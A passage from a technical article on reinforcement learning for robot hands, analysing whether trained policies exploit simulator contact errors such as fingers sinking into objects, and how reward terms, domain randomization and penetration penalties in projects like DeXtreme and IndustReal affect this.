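Neither measure discourages a finger that has already sunk into the cube and stopped. Its joints aren't moving and its commanded position isn't changing, so the penalties on joint motion and command changes are both zero. The remaining action penalty would be at most 0.016 for 16 joints if commands run from −1 to 1. A lodged finger would therefore incur a slightly smaller penalty than one that keeps changing its grip to walk the cube around, which is how in-hand reorientation normally works. No reward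 term includes joint torque or the force on the cube.

### Ranges that widen during training

For its best policies, *DeXtreme* adapted OpenAI's automatic domain randomization (ADR) to thousands of parallel scenes. The simulator uses 40 per cent of them to test the policy at the boundaries of the randomization ranges, and moves a boundary only after 256 new episodes there. A range still widens when the policy averages more than 20 consecutive successes, but narrows only when the average falls below 5.

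OpenAI's lower threshold was 10, so its method would have moved a boundary inward if the policy averaged seven targets there, while this project's method leaves the boundary in place. The team also chose a separate step size for each property, which took more tuning but made training more stable.

The ranges below multiply each property's default value, except for the delay.

| Property | Starting range | Final range |
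|---|---|---|
| Friction of the cube | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Friction of the hand | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Joint stiffness | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.52 |
| Joint damping | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.43 to 1.6 |
| Joint effort | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Mass of the cube | 0.4 to 1.6 | unchanged |
| Size of the cube | 0.95 to 1.05 | unchanged |
| Delay, in actions | 0 | 0 to 1.5 |

The range for the cube's friction includes a factor of 0.01, which means almost no friction. About 6 per cent of ordinary training episodes would have a factor below 0.1. Success at the low end might look suspicious, because a normal pinch grip needs friction, but a finger lodged in the cube could hold it without any.

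There are more ordinary explanations. The cube rests on an upturned palm, and fingers can turn it by pushing on its sides. The team noticed that its ADR policies tended to cage the cube with the fingers, and caging works without much friction. Friction at a contact also depends on how the engine combines the two surfaces' values, so a slippery cube in a rougher hand may not slide freely. The paper doesn't report penetration depth, which would help decide between these explanations.

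ADR raised the upper bound of the joint effort range from 1.1 to 2.49 and left the lower bound at 0.9. Effort probably means the limit on a joint's torque. If the default is accurate, a grip that needs motors 20 per cent stronger than the real ones would work in about 81 per cent of ordinary training episodes. By the earlier argument about randomization, training should favour that grip unless it does great harm in the other 19 per cent.

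This can happen because ADR widens a range wherever the policy performs well, including in directions that make the task easier. A policy trained with wide ranges may therefore not have trained mostly on difficult or realistic cases. The team also points out that ADR, which tests one property at a time, ignores how properties interact, so the result can depend on which range widens first. The team partly offset this by running ADR separately on each of the eight GPUs.

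Some of the limits on randomization come from simulating all the scenes together. Isaac Gym couldn't change collision shapes during a run, so the ranges for mass and size stayed fixed. All the scenes on a GPU shared one gravity value, which was resampled every 720 simulation steps. The published ranges don't include the length of the physics step, the number of solver iterations or the distances at which contacts start and settle, so any overlap those settings allow is possible in every scene.

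### Scores in simulation and on the hand

The team ran each policy ten times on each of three days. As with Dactyl, the score is the number of targets reached in a row.

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Means on the hand | Medians on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 35 | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 14.5, 9.5, 9.5 |
| Ranges set by ADR | 38.4 | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14, 20.5, 12 |
| ADR, holding each target for 10 frames | 33.3 | 21.0, 20.1, 16.6 | 16.5, 15.5, 11.5 |

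In simulation, the ADR policy was only about 10 per cent better than the one with manual ranges, but on the real hand its average over the three days was about twice as high, at 25.1 compared with 12.2. The means need some care because a few long runs affect them strongly. The highest mean, 27.8, includes a run of 112 targets and would be 18.4 without it.

As noted earlier, a cube can earn the bonus while spinning past the target. In the last row, a target counted only after the policy had kept the cube within 0.4 radians of it for ten frames, which it hadn't been trained to do. The mean on the hand fell by about a quarter, to 19.2, so most of the successes didn't depend on flinging the cube through the right orientation. They didn't depend on overlap either, because the hand was physical.

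The policy with manual ranges sometimes let the cube get stuck in one position and couldn't free it, while the ADR policies could. The team attributes this to the ADR policies' more varied training. Friction on the real hand also caused trouble when tape left on the palm from another project kept the cube from sliding, and the fingers then pushed at it aggressively. The team removed the tape from the palm but left it on the sides of the fingers, where it improved the grip.

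The ADR policies also didn't consistently match OpenAI's best block policy from 2019. The team's possible explanations are errors in locating the cube, too little variety in training, and a thumb that had a loose wire connection during most of the trials. These problems could make even a sound grip fail on the real hand, so the gap between simulated and real scores can't be used to estimate how often the policy relied on false contact.

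### Policies that look the same in simulation

Policies trained with the same settings but different random seeds also behaved quite differently on the real hand. *DeXtreme* suggests that there is a "null space" of policies that perform about equally well in simulation but unequally in reality. The team suspects this but says it has no rigorous experiments to support it.

The idea fits the earlier point that a sound grip and a false one can earn the same return. The seed could affect which one a policy learns. But policies could also differ in how well they handle camera delays or a weak thumb, and those differences might not show up in simulation either. Variation between seeds shows that simulated return doesn't capture everything important about a policy, but the cause could be something other than contact.

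### Replayed poses that overlapped

*DeXtreme* reports interpenetration in one place, in a test that went from the real world to simulation. The team recorded the positions of the real hand and cube, then reproduced them in the simulator with the physics switched on, where the hand and cube sometimes overlapped.

The team attributes the apparent overlap between the fingers and the cube to errors in its camera-based estimate of the cube's pose. On simulated test images, those estimates were off by an average of 1.9, 4.1 and 6.9 millimetres along the three axes and by 5.3 degrees in rotation. Position errors of that size in all three directions would shift the estimated cube by about 8 millimetres. The rotation error could move a corner by another 5 millimetres, easily enough in total to make the cube overlap a finger that was only touching it.

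The overlap was therefore already in the recorded poses before the simulator calculated any contact forces, much as it is in motion-capture references, so it isn't evidence of a contact exploit. The team thinks that using the recordings to calibrate the cube's physical properties could have improved transfer, but the overlap made this difficult. OpenAI had calibrated its simulated hand without an object in it, so neither project had a direct check on how the simulated fingers pressed against what they held.

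### A policy that throws objects

Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021), in *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, considered whether their policy was exploiting the simulator. Working entirely in simulation, they trained a Shadow Hand in Isaac Gym to reorient more than 2,000 objects of different shapes. When the palm faced up, the policy learned to throw an object spinning into the air and catch it as it reached the target orientation.

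The objects weighed only 50 to 150 grams in training, which raised the worry that they were unrealistically light. Chen and colleagues therefore tried household objects of 300 to 500 grams, and the policy still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. They also checked the peak torques at the joints and judged that a real hand could supply them. They conclude that the policy might still be exploiting the simulator, but that their analysis so far indicates otherwise.

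Both checks make excessive motor force less likely. They are weaker against a throw powered by depenetration, because the simulator supplies that push and it may not show up as a high joint torque. In the earlier example, removing 10 millimetres of overlap in a single step threw a block upward at 1.2 metres per second. The block would be in the air for about a quarter of a second, and would need to spin at about 13 radians per second to make a half turn in that time. Extra weight wouldn't necessarily expose such a throw, because the correction sets a target separation speed, and a heavier object may leave just as fast if the finger doesn't recoil much more. Measuring the overlap just before release would be a better check for depenetration.

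Randomization gives limited evidence about whether a policy exploits errors in simulated contact. On the larger set of objects, a policy trained without it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but 84 per cent when mass, friction, joint damping and noise varied. Training with that variation raised success under the varied conditions to 88 per cent. So the policies didn't need one exact value of friction or mass, but every test used the same contact solver.

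The reward penalized large actions to keep the motion smooth. Each joint's target could also move at most 0.33 radians per action, which is a loose limit on speed because it allows almost 20 radians per second at 60 actions a second.

### Changing the task during training

Chen and colleagues also turned the hand palm down. With the reward unchanged, the policy never succeeded, because objects fell before it could learn to catch them. To solve this, the team first trained a separate policy to lift objects from a table, saved about 250 final positions for each object, and started the reorientation episodes from those. Success rose to more than 80 per cent on the larger set of objects and more than 50 per cent on household objects.

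For the household objects, the team then started training with gravity at 1 m/s² upward, toward the palm, and shifted it in steps to the normal 9.81 m/s² downward as the success rate improved. This raised success from 45 to 67 per cent for a simplified policy that observes only joint angles and the object's position and rotation error.

The paper says both changes were meant to make the task learnable, but they could also affect contact errors. If a finger had sunk slightly into an object at the end of a lift, the saved position would include that overlap, and the next episode would start with it. A hold learned in weak gravity can be flimsy, although the policy has to improve it, or exploit the simulator more effectively, as gravity increases. The paper doesn't test either possibility.

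In Isaac Gym's TriFinger task, a three-fingered robot moves a cube across a flat surface. Only for the first 50 million steps of training, the reward includes a term that depends on how far each fingertip has moved toward the cube's centre. Makoviychuk and colleagues included this term because earlier work had found it helpful, presumably for getting the fingers to the cube.

A fingertip can't reach the centre of a solid cube, but if the reward term is for moving towards that centre, a simulated fingertip that sinks 2 millimetres below the surface receives slightly more reward than one that stops at the surface. The extra reward doesn't keep growing, because the term measures changes in distance and backing out subtracts as much as going in added. The term is removed after 50 million steps. A policy that learned to press inward may continue to do so, but later training no longer rewards it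 directly. The TriFinger policies succeeded in 55 per cent of physical trials, so they can't have needed overlap every time.

A designer may want to introduce a penalty late, because a penalty on movement can teach an untrained policy to keep its fingers still. But if the policy has found an exploit by then, the penalty will only discourage it if the exploit then earns less reward than another behavior the policy has learned.

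### Rewarding speed instead of a target

Some projects train a hand to keep an object turning instead of bringing it to a particular orientation. HORA does this with an Allegro Hand, and PenSpin does it with pens. If the reward were proportional to rotation speed, a sudden push from depenetration could produce a very large reward. One action with the object spinning at 20 radians per second would yield as much reward as 20 actions at 1 radian per second.

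A cap on the rewarded speed would remove most of that gain. With a cap of 1 radian per second, the sudden spin would earn no more reward than one action of steady turning. A penalty on the object's linear speed would also discourage the push, because a push hard enough to spin an object usually moves it too. *DeXtreme* penalizes the speed of the joints but not of the cube, so a kick that sends the cube through its target orientation could still earn the full bonus.

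Both measures would be useful even in a perfect simulator, because real hands drop objects that move too fast. Including them in a reward therefore wouldn't show that the designers had seen an exploit. They would also do little to stop an object from turning slowly on a lodged finger, because its speed would stay below any reasonable limit.

Abuelsamen reports that HORA fails on objects less than 4 centimetres across because the fingers collide with each other. This is a limit of the hand's geometry, so not every failure of an object-spinning policy is a sign of bad contact physics.

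### When the code and the paper disagree

A published reward table may not match the released code. Abuelsamen compared papers with their released code and found eight real mismatches. Another 31 apparent mismatches had other explanations, such as an unreleased component or a later version of the code.

The eight projects include *DeXtreme*, PenSpin, DexPBT and Visual Dexterity. DexPBT trains an Allegro Hand mounted on a robot arm, and Visual Dexterity reorients objects with the hand facing down. PhysHOI, which trains simulated people to imitate recorded handling of objects, has the clearest mismatch.

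| Project | In the paper | In the released code |
|---|---|---|
| *DeXtreme* | Weight of −0.25 on changes of action | −0.2 in the ADR settings, −0.01 in the manual settings |
| DexPBT | Four reward terms | Eight terms, one of them multiplied by zero |
| PenSpin | Random pushes of 0.2 times the object's mass, with probability 0.25 | Size and probability both zero |
| PhysHOI | Weights of 0.1 and 0.01 on the object's rotation error | The rotation error itself replaced by zero |
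| Visual Dexterity | 32,000 training scenes | 8,000, or 16,384 in a parent file |

Abuelsamen doesn't list a drop penalty. The Isaac Gym paper reports its fall penalty of zero, so that isn't a mismatch of this kind either. The code is still easy to misread, because its comment mentions a fall penalty and readers can tell only from the number that it has no effect.

For *DeXtreme*, the difference between −0.25 and −0.2 hardly matters, but −0.01 is 25 times weaker than the printed value. If the team used the released settings, the policies with manual and automatic ranges trained on different rewards as well as different randomization, and either could have contributed to their twofold difference on the hand. However, *DeXtreme* describes its best manual policy as slightly smoother than the ADR policy, whereas a weaker penalty on abrupt changes should have made it jerkier.

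PenSpin's setting has the clearest connection to contact exploits. Random pushes can dislodge an object from a weak false grip, so training without them removes one obstacle to such a grip. But Abuelsamen has only medium confidence in this comparison and warns that an experiment may not have used the public default. Researchers often replace such values when they start a run, so the zeros in PenSpin's public defaults don't establish that it trained without pushes.

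Abuelsamen wrote to each listed paper's authors before publishing the comparison, and removed one case because of a reply. In another reply, PianoMime's first author confirmed that the piano-playing project's released code had produced the results and that the paper described the reward imprecisely. The other mismatches remain unexplained. Reproducing one of these policies, or testing it for a contact exploit, would require the settings used in its training run.

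## Do rewards for contact and force make grasps more physical?

The rewards in Dactyl and most of its successors depend on what happens to the object, not on how the fingers hold it. A few projects also reward a policy for touching the object, touching it in a particular place or pressing with a particular force, and some penalize it for hitting too hard. The evidence so far suggests that some of these rewards help a policy find useful contacts, and that some let a user set how hard the hand squeezes. It doesn't show whether they also steer training away from false grips, because none of the projects below measured how far the fingers sank into the object while the trained policy ran. Any effect on overlap has to be inferred from the reward formulas.

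| What the reward depends on | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a finger touches the object | w·c | c is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise |
| Where it touches | Σ 1/(1 + α·d) | d is the distance from a fingertip to its assigned point |
| How hard it presses | w·exp(−(F − F*)² / 2σ²) | F is the contact force and F* the commanded force |
| How suddenly the force rises | −(1 − a(m))·m | m is the rise in force since the last action; a(m) is near 1 for small rises and near 0 for large ones |

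### Touch as a yes-or-no signal

AnyRotate trains a hand with touch-sensing fingertips to rotate objects whichever way the hand faces. According to Abuelsamen, its reward has ten weighted terms and scores fingertip contacts as good or bad. In its simplest form, such a score is two touch flags with opposite signs:

r = w₁·c_good − w₂·c_bad

A fingertip resting on an object's surface and one 5 millimetres inside it both count as touching, so they earn the same reward unless the definition of a bad contact includes depth. Abuelsamen found no measure of interpenetration in AnyRotate's reward. AnyRotate's policy also runs on a physical hand using readings from real touch sensors, which limits how much it could have depended on overlap. Its performance fell as the hand turned from palm up or down to thumb up or down, but weaker support from the palm could explain the drop without any contact exploit.

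With soft contact, a touch flag may require some overlap, because the restoring force is zero when the surfaces only just meet. Abuelsamen describes a simulated sensor, Tactile Genesis, that switches on when the overlap exceeds 0.5 millimetres and off when it falls below 0.2 millimetres. A reward tied to this sensor would go only to fingers that had entered the object. A rubber fingertip could plausibly squash by half a millimetre, so this overlap isn't an exploit in itself. But the flag is a problem because it stays at 1 however much deeper the finger goes.

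Rewarding the amount of contact creates a stronger incentive. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETac*, trained a simulated Shadow Hand to grasp objects without vision, using up to 1,000 virtual touch points spread over the hand. Their contact reward is

r = (links touching / all links) + 5 × (points touching / all points)

where a link is a rigid segment of the hand, such as the palm or the last section of a finger. If nothing touches, the second part becomes −0.5. With a fifth of the points touching, it is 1, as large as the reward for a successful grasp.

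The team added this term to prevent slipping. But when a rounded fingertip of radius R sinks to depth δ in a flat face, 2πRδ of its area lies below the surface. With an 8-millimetre radius, that is about 50 square millimetres at a depth of 1 millimetre and 250 at 5 millimetres. *ETac* finds touching points from their signed distance to the object, which presumably includes points below the surface, so the deeper fingertip would earn about five times as much from the second part. Rewarding area isn't wrong in principle, since a real rubber fingertip also spreads as it presses, but a rigid simulated fingertip can keep gaining area at depths that real rubber could not reach.

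No experiment shows that the policy did this. Xu and colleagues varied what the policy could observe, and its success rate was 84 per cent with touch points over the whole hand, 73 per cent with touch points only on the fingertips, and 63 per cent with the object's pose instead of touch points. They didn't remove the contact reward to measure its effect, and they haven't yet run the grasping policy on a physical hand.

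### Touching a chosen place

The formula for place in the table above comes from two projects on two-handed manipulation that Abuelsamen describes. In one, the hands manipulate a bottle, and the left fingertips have assigned points on the base while the right fingertips have points on the lid.

This reward falls when a finger sinks past its assigned point, so it may discourage overlap better than a touch flag, depending on where on the finger the designers measure from. Take an illustrative α of 100 per metre. If the measuring point is on the skin, a fingertip on the object's surface earns 1 and one that is 5 millimetres inside earns 0.67. If the measuring point is 8 millimetres beneath the skin, the same fingertips are 8 and 3 millimetres from their target and earn 0.56 and 0.77, so the formula rewards overlap.

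Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, don't assign contact points in advance. They reward contacts that the policy has rarely made before. Their method divides the object's surface into 32 regions, sorts combinations of current and target pose into up to 256 groups, and counts how often each finger has touched each region in each group. For a four-fingered hand, that makes 32,768 separate counts. A contact that has occurred n times before has a novelty weight of 1/√(n + 1), and the score S is the sum of these weights over the touching fingers, divided by the number of fingers. The reward is

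r = α·max(0, S − S_best)

where S_best is the highest score so far in the episode and α is 240 for in-hand reorientation.

With four fingers, one finger's first contact of a new kind earns 60, but after 99 earlier contacts of that kind, it earns 6. Because S can't exceed 1, the term adds at most 240 to an episode, slightly less than the 250 for reaching a target orientation. A finger that stays lodged in the object earns nothing more from this term, whereas a touch flag would reward it at every action.

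The method still doesn't check for overlap. It registers a contact when a marked point on the finger is within 5 millimetres of a sampled point on the object and the force exceeds 0.01 newtons. The distance is unsigned, so a finger point 4 millimetres below the object's surface can pass the distance test.

A companion reward draws the fingers toward regions they have seldom touched. It sums the novelty weights of all the surface points, each multiplied by exp(−distance / 3 cm), and again rewards only improvement within the episode. In this basic form, it can favour penetration, because a finger inside the object is closer to the far side. For a ball with a 3 cm radius and equal counts everywhere, the sum is about 8% higher 5 mm below the surface than at the surface, and 24% higher at the centre.

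The appendix to *ContactExplorer* describes an optional weight that removes this incentive by excluding surface points that face away from the finger. From inside a convex object, every surface point faces away, so the sum drops to zero. The paper doesn't present the weight as protection against overlap, and because the reward never falls below zero, it doesn't penalize a finger for sinking in. But it doesn't encourage sinking in either, whereas a reward based on contact area can.

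Liu and colleagues trained policies with and without the two contact rewards, using five random seeds for each.

| Task | Success without contact rewards | Success with both |
|---|---|---|
| In-hand reorientation | 78% | 86% |
| Retrieving a cube from a narrow container | 0% | 88% |
| Average of seven tasks | 58% | 86% |

The gain in reorientation is uncertain because the standard deviation across seeds was 12 percentage points in both conditions. In a separate test with five robot hands, the contact rewards roughly doubled the number of consecutive successes for most hands. The clearest result is in the retrieval task, where the policy never succeeded without the contact rewards. With either contact reward alone, its success rate averaged 36 per cent with a standard deviation of 44 points, so some seeds must have done well while others failed.

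These results concern how easily a policy discovers contacts that work in the simulator. In a test on a real robot that had to pull an object from a tight row, the contact rewards raised the number of attempts that exposed the object from 11 to 23 out of 30, and the number that also carried it to its goal from 1 to 10. The gain therefore held outside the simulator, but it could come from better exploration, with no change in how much the fingers overlapped the object in training. For reorientation, the team replayed simulated actions on the real hand and obtained consistent 90-degree turns, but reported no comparison with a policy trained without the contact rewards.

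### Pressing with a commanded force

*Closing the Reality Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses force rewards to let a user set how hard a hand grips. In simulation, objects fall toward the palm of a fixed five-fingered hand, which learns to catch and hold them. The policy receives a force command between 0 and 1. While a finger touches the object, the policy earns one reward for keeping that finger's contact force near its target and another, of the same form, for keeping joint torque near its target.

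The thumb has a looser rule. It earns the full reward for any contact force from 0.01 to 200 and any torque from 0.01 to 1.1, so its reward depends on little more than whether it is in contact. The other fingers' force reward has a σ of 0.10, so a force 0.1 from the target earns 61 per cent of the maximum and a force 0.3 away earns 1 per cent. That σ suits forces scaled from 0 to 1, as in the team's calibration, but on that scale the thumb's upper limit of 200 would exclude nothing. The paper gives neither the units nor the weights of the two rewards.

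| Rewards used | Range of contact force |
|---|---|
| Force and torque | 44.5 to 93.9 |
| Force only | 37.3 to 70.0 |
| Torque only | 38.5 to 47.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from this ablation that a robust, adaptive grasp needs both rewards. The figures support a narrower claim, that using both gave the widest range of forces and the closest match between measured and commanded force, so the user had more control over the grip. An earlier version of the paper, ByteDance Seed's *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), lists preventing slip and excessive deformation as part of the aim. The ablation didn't measure slip, deformation or how often the hand dropped the object, and it had no run with both rewards removed.

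A policy can meet a force target without a sound grip because F is the force the simulator outputs. In the earlier example of a 50-gram block with soft contacts, 5 newtons corresponds to 2 millimetres of overlap, so a 5-newton target is also a target of 2 millimetres of overlap. A finger lodged in the block earns the full reward if it presses with 5 newtons.

The false forces described earlier can also inflate a force reward. Suppose a fingertip touches a block at two points and presses with 1.5 newtons at each, for a true total of 3 newtons. The solver adds spurious friction of 2 newtons at each point, in opposite directions. The friction cancels, so the combined force is still 3 newtons. But the force at each point has a magnitude of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 newtons, so a reward based on the sum of the magnitudes would use 5 newtons. The policy could then meet a 5-newton target while squeezing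 with only 3, and its grip on a physical object would be too weak. A reward based on the combined force avoids this particular error.

Rewarding joint torque might expose some false forces, since a finger can't keep pressing with 5 newtons unless its motors supply the corresponding torque. But in Zhao and colleagues' reward, force and torque have separate targets, and no term penalizes a mismatch between them.

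The same paper computes simulated touch from overlap. Each fingertip has 120 virtual sensors, and a sensor registers contact when it lies beneath the object's surface. A formula for the stiffness of rubber then converts the sensor's depth into a force. The paper doesn't make clear whether the force reward uses this value or the physics engine's own contact force. If it uses this value, the reward is highest at one particular depth of overlap. The designers intend the overlap to represent squashed rubber, so this would be reasonable as long as the depth matches how far the real fingertip compresses.

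*Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) rewards a different property of the forces. According to Abuelsamen, it uses a friction-cone wrench margin, which measures how much extra force and torque the grip could resist before slipping. For a single contact, the basic idea is

margin = μ·f_n − |f_t|

where f_n is the force pressing the surfaces together, f_t is the sideways force and μ is the friction coefficient. The contact slips when the margin reaches zero.

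This reward comes closer to defining a good grasp than the others because it depends on whether friction could hold the object. But the margin grows as the finger presses harder, and with soft contacts, pressing harder means the finger overlaps the object more deeply. If the finger goes far enough into a thin object, the far surface may become the nearest one, and the simulator may then compute the pressing direction from the wrong face. Both problems follow from the formula and from how simulators handle contact, but no experiment has shown a policy exploiting them.

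### When a penalty teaches the hand not to touch

Penalizing forceful contact can go wrong in the opposite way. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated Shadow Hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons. Success earned 1 point and ended the episode. To encourage gentleness, they penalized a rise in force of m newtons between one action and the next by

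(1 − a(m))·m, where a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The penalty is 0.12 for a rise of 1 newton and almost 5 for a rise of 5 newtons. Building up to 5 newtons over five actions therefore adds up to a penalty of about 0.6, which leaves a net reward of 0.4 after the one point for success. Reaching 5 newtons in a single action gives a net reward of about −4. At 20 actions per second, the gradual increase takes only a quarter of a second, so a policy that can press gently gets the most reward by doing so.

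An untrained policy can't yet make gentle contact, so it incurs penalties for forceful contact before it finds the reward. When Huang and colleagues added only the penalty, the policies learned to avoid contact altogether. They fixed this by adding a curiosity reward for situations where the policy's own model predicted the penalty badly, and they reduced this reward where the penalty was large. The policies then learned the task as quickly as without any penalty, and with gentler contacts. A curiosity reward based on the hand's movements in general didn't work as well, because the policies explored new hand positions and touched the block only occasionally. The team found the same pattern on a physical Shadow Hand, with three training runs for each method.

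In a second task, policies learned to avoid a "fragile" block without an explicit force penalty. If the force on the block rose by more than 3 newtons at once, the block broke and the episode ended with a loss of 0.5, while success earned 5. Policies trained only on this task reward broke the block a few times and then stayed away from it.

In-hand reorientation is less prone to this failure because the object starts in the hand, but a policy can similarly fail to learn to move the object. Abuelsamen reports that RotateIt, an in-hand rotation method, begins training without a penalty on unwanted rotation, then phases it in gradually. When the penalty applied from the start, the policy learned only to hold the object still.

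An impact penalty would do little about a finger lodged in an object, because the penalty applies to sudden rises in force and the lodged finger's force is steady. It could discourage a policy from using the simulator's correction to kick an object, since the force would jump, but only if the force readings captured that jump. The gentle-pressing task compared forces every 50 milliseconds, so a kick that lasts one physics step could begin and end between two readings.

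PhysHOI, the imitation project mentioned earlier, met the avoidance problem without penalizing contact at all. Abuelsamen explains that touching the object tended to push it off its recorded path, which lowered the reward for imitation, so policies could do better by leaving it alone. PhysHOI's answer was a contact-graph term, which compares the pairs of bodies that touch in the simulation with those that touched in the recording. It multiplies this term by three others:

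r = r_body · r_object · r_interaction · r_contact

Multiplying the four reward terms penalizes a policy for ignoring contact much more than averaging them would. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1. A policy that avoids the object might score 0.9 on each of the first three terms and 0.1 on contact, for a product of 0.07. A policy that touches the object clumsily might score 0.7 on each of the first three and 0.9 on contact, for a product of 0.31. With averaging, the two policies would score 0.70 and 0.75, so training would favor contact much less.

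On the GRAB recordings, PhysHOI succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for a baseline built on DeepMimic, an earlier method for imitating motion. The two methods differ in more than the contact-graph reward, so this gap doesn't show how much that reward contributed. Like a touch flag, the contact graph records whether two bodies touch but not how deeply they overlap, so a policy that reproduced the overlap in GRAB's recordings would still match the graph.

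### Two reorientation methods out of 21, not three

Abuelsamen counted three of 21 in-hand reorientation methods that reward some measure of contact between hand and object. A fourth method, Visual Dexterity, has a contact term that instead penalizes contact between the object and the table, which discourages the hand from using the table to help turn the object. That term is off by default in the released code.

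The three that remained were AnyRotate's good and bad contacts, the friction-cone margin, and the commanded force in *Closing the Reality Gap*. The last shouldn't be counted, because Zhao and colleagues trained separate policies for grasping and for rotating a cube, and only the grasping policy has force and torque rewards. The rotation policy gets a continuous reward for being close to its target orientation and position, a bonus of 250 for reaching the target, and a small penalty for abrupt changes of action. It also observes contact forces, which helped on the physical hand, but no part of its reward depends on them.

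That leaves two of the 21 methods. But the survey doesn't cover the whole field, and Liu and colleagues also reward contact during reorientation. The correction doesn't affect Abuelsamen's other finding, that none of the 21 methods penalizes interpenetration in the policy's reward, though one penalizes it while preparing reference motions, before the policy is trained.

### Is it better to leave contact out?

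Dactyl is the best argument for a reward without contact terms, because OpenAI's block policies worked on a physical hand without any. A reward based on the object lets the policy find contacts that suit the robot, even if a designer might not choose them. *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data* (2024) offers some experimental support. Abuelsamen reports that performance fell when its team added a reward for matching human fingertip positions.

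Using simulated contact as a training target is also risky, because rewarding contact forces gives a policy a direct incentive to exploit the solver's errors. Abuelsamen adds that a quantity the policy optimizes can't also serve as an independent check on it, because the policy may learn to score well without having the property the score is meant to measure.

Despite these objections, an object-only reward can still favour a grasp with a finger lodged inside the object, because such a grasp rarely drops it. The concern about independent checks applies only to the measure used in the reward, so a designer could reward fingertip force and still judge the result by penetration depth.

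In some tasks, a contact term is hard to avoid. If the user wants to control grip strength, the reward has to depend on force. If the policy never finds a useful contact, as in the retrieval task, rewarding the object's movement gives it nothing to learn from. Both reasons are weaker for a block that starts on an upturned palm, where the hand is already touching it and any grip that turns it is acceptable, so leaving contact out of Dactyl's reward was reasonable. Adding a touch flag or a force target would probably not have discouraged overlap, since a finger inside the block can satisfy both. Penalizing penetration depth directly would be a better way to discourage it.

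## Can interpenetration be penalized or simulated away during training?

The best-documented attempt to penalize penetration depth during training is *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which used a two-fingered gripper rather than a robot hand. It trained a simulated robot arm to push a peg into a hole and reduced the reward when the peg sank into the material around the hole. Other projects have tried to prevent overlap with more detailed collision detection, or have started training with deliberately unrealistic physics that they removed as the policy improved.

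### A penalty for pushing a peg into the wall

The pegs were 8 to 16 millimetres wide, and the sockets they fit into left only 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance. Tang and colleagues consider some overlap unavoidable in this kind of simulator, especially when it has to run in real time, and warn that a policy can exploit it. Their simulation-aware policy update gives an attempt less weight the more the peg overlapped the socket.

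A GPU program measures the overlap between the peg and the socket. It samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg, places them where the peg currently is, and finds the distance from each one to the socket's surface. For points inside the socket's material, this distance is the penetration depth. The program returns the largest depth, d.

Two rules then use d. A filter leaves the attempt out of the policy update if d is more than 1 millimetre. A weight multiplies the attempt's total reward by

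1 − tanh(d/s)

where s is a scale that the designer chooses. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as d grows, so the weight falls from 1 toward 0. With s set to 1 millimetre for illustration, an attempt that earned 100 points would count as follows.

| Depth | Neither rule | Filter only | Weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 mm | 100 | 100 | 54 | 54 |
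| 0.9 mm | 100 | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| 1.5 mm | 100 | left out | 9 | left out |

Tang and colleagues trained an insertion policy under each of these four conditions, then tested each policy in simulation with five random seeds of 1,000 trials. They calculated success rates at several depth limits, from 0.5 millimetres to no limit. The policies trained with neither rule, with only the filter, or with only the weight succeeded in no more than 40 per cent of trials, whether at the strictest limit or with no limit. The policy trained with both rules succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 per cent of trials, depending on the limit.

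### Why did it take both rules?

Tang and colleagues don't explain why the combination did so much better, but the table suggests a reason. The filter alone doesn't discourage deep overlap, because the policy learns nothing from attempts it excludes. It also gives full reward to attempts with 0.9 millimetres of overlap, more than the hole's entire clearance. If the clearance is 0.5 millimetres across the diameter, a real peg can sit at most 0.25 millimetres off centre, while a simulated peg allowed to overlap by 0.9 millimetres can sit 1.15 millimetres off centre.

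With the weight alone, an attempt with 1.5 millimetres of overlap keeps only 9 of its 100 points, so the training algorithm treats it much like a failure and discourages everything the policy did, including a good approach to the hole. With both rules, the filter removes such attempts and the weight favours those with less overlap among the rest. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't obviously imply that each rule alone would do so badly.

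Chance may also have played a part. The team describes training policies with each strategy and then testing each one over five seeds, so the seeds seem to apply only to the tests. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from one training run to the next, and thousands of tests of the same policy don't measure that variation.

The result doesn't show that the other three policies had exploited overlap. A policy that had learned to push pegs through the wall would have a high overall success rate but few clean successes. The policy trained without depth information did badly on both measures, so overlap wasn't an easy way for it to succeed. Overlap may have made training harder, for instance because pegs stuck in the wall or the simulator's correction threw them off course.

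It is also unclear how often the successful policy avoided overlap. According to the results caption, the team calculated the success rate only among episodes that stayed under the depth limit, so a policy could overlap badly in half of its attempts and still score 85 per cent on the rest. According to the main text, an episode counted as a success only if it stayed under the limit, which would be stronger evidence that the policy inserted pegs cleanly.

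### What would change for a hand?

A hand has many more surfaces to check. An Allegro Hand has 16 moving joints, which gives about 17 rigid parts including the palm. Sampling 1,000 points on each part at every action, for 8 seconds at 30 actions per second, would take about 4 million distance queries. One check of a peg takes 1,000. The cost would be much lower for a cube, because its shape allows a direct formula for the depth of a point inside it:

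depth = half the cube's width − max(|x|, |y|, |z|)

where x, y and z are the point's coordinates from the cube's centre, measured along its edges. For *DeXtreme*'s 6.5-centimetre cube, a point on a fingertip that is 30 millimetres from the centre along one axis, and closer along the others, is 2.5 millimetres deep.

The filter would also need to work differently, because a hand touches its object almost continuously. Suppose each second of reorientation carries a 2 per cent chance that some finger sinks more than 1 millimetre into the cube. In an episode of 50 targets at 4 seconds each, the chance of never exceeding that limit is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. A filter on the deepest overlap in an episode would exclude almost every long run, including the most successful ones. Penalizing each action separately would avoid this.

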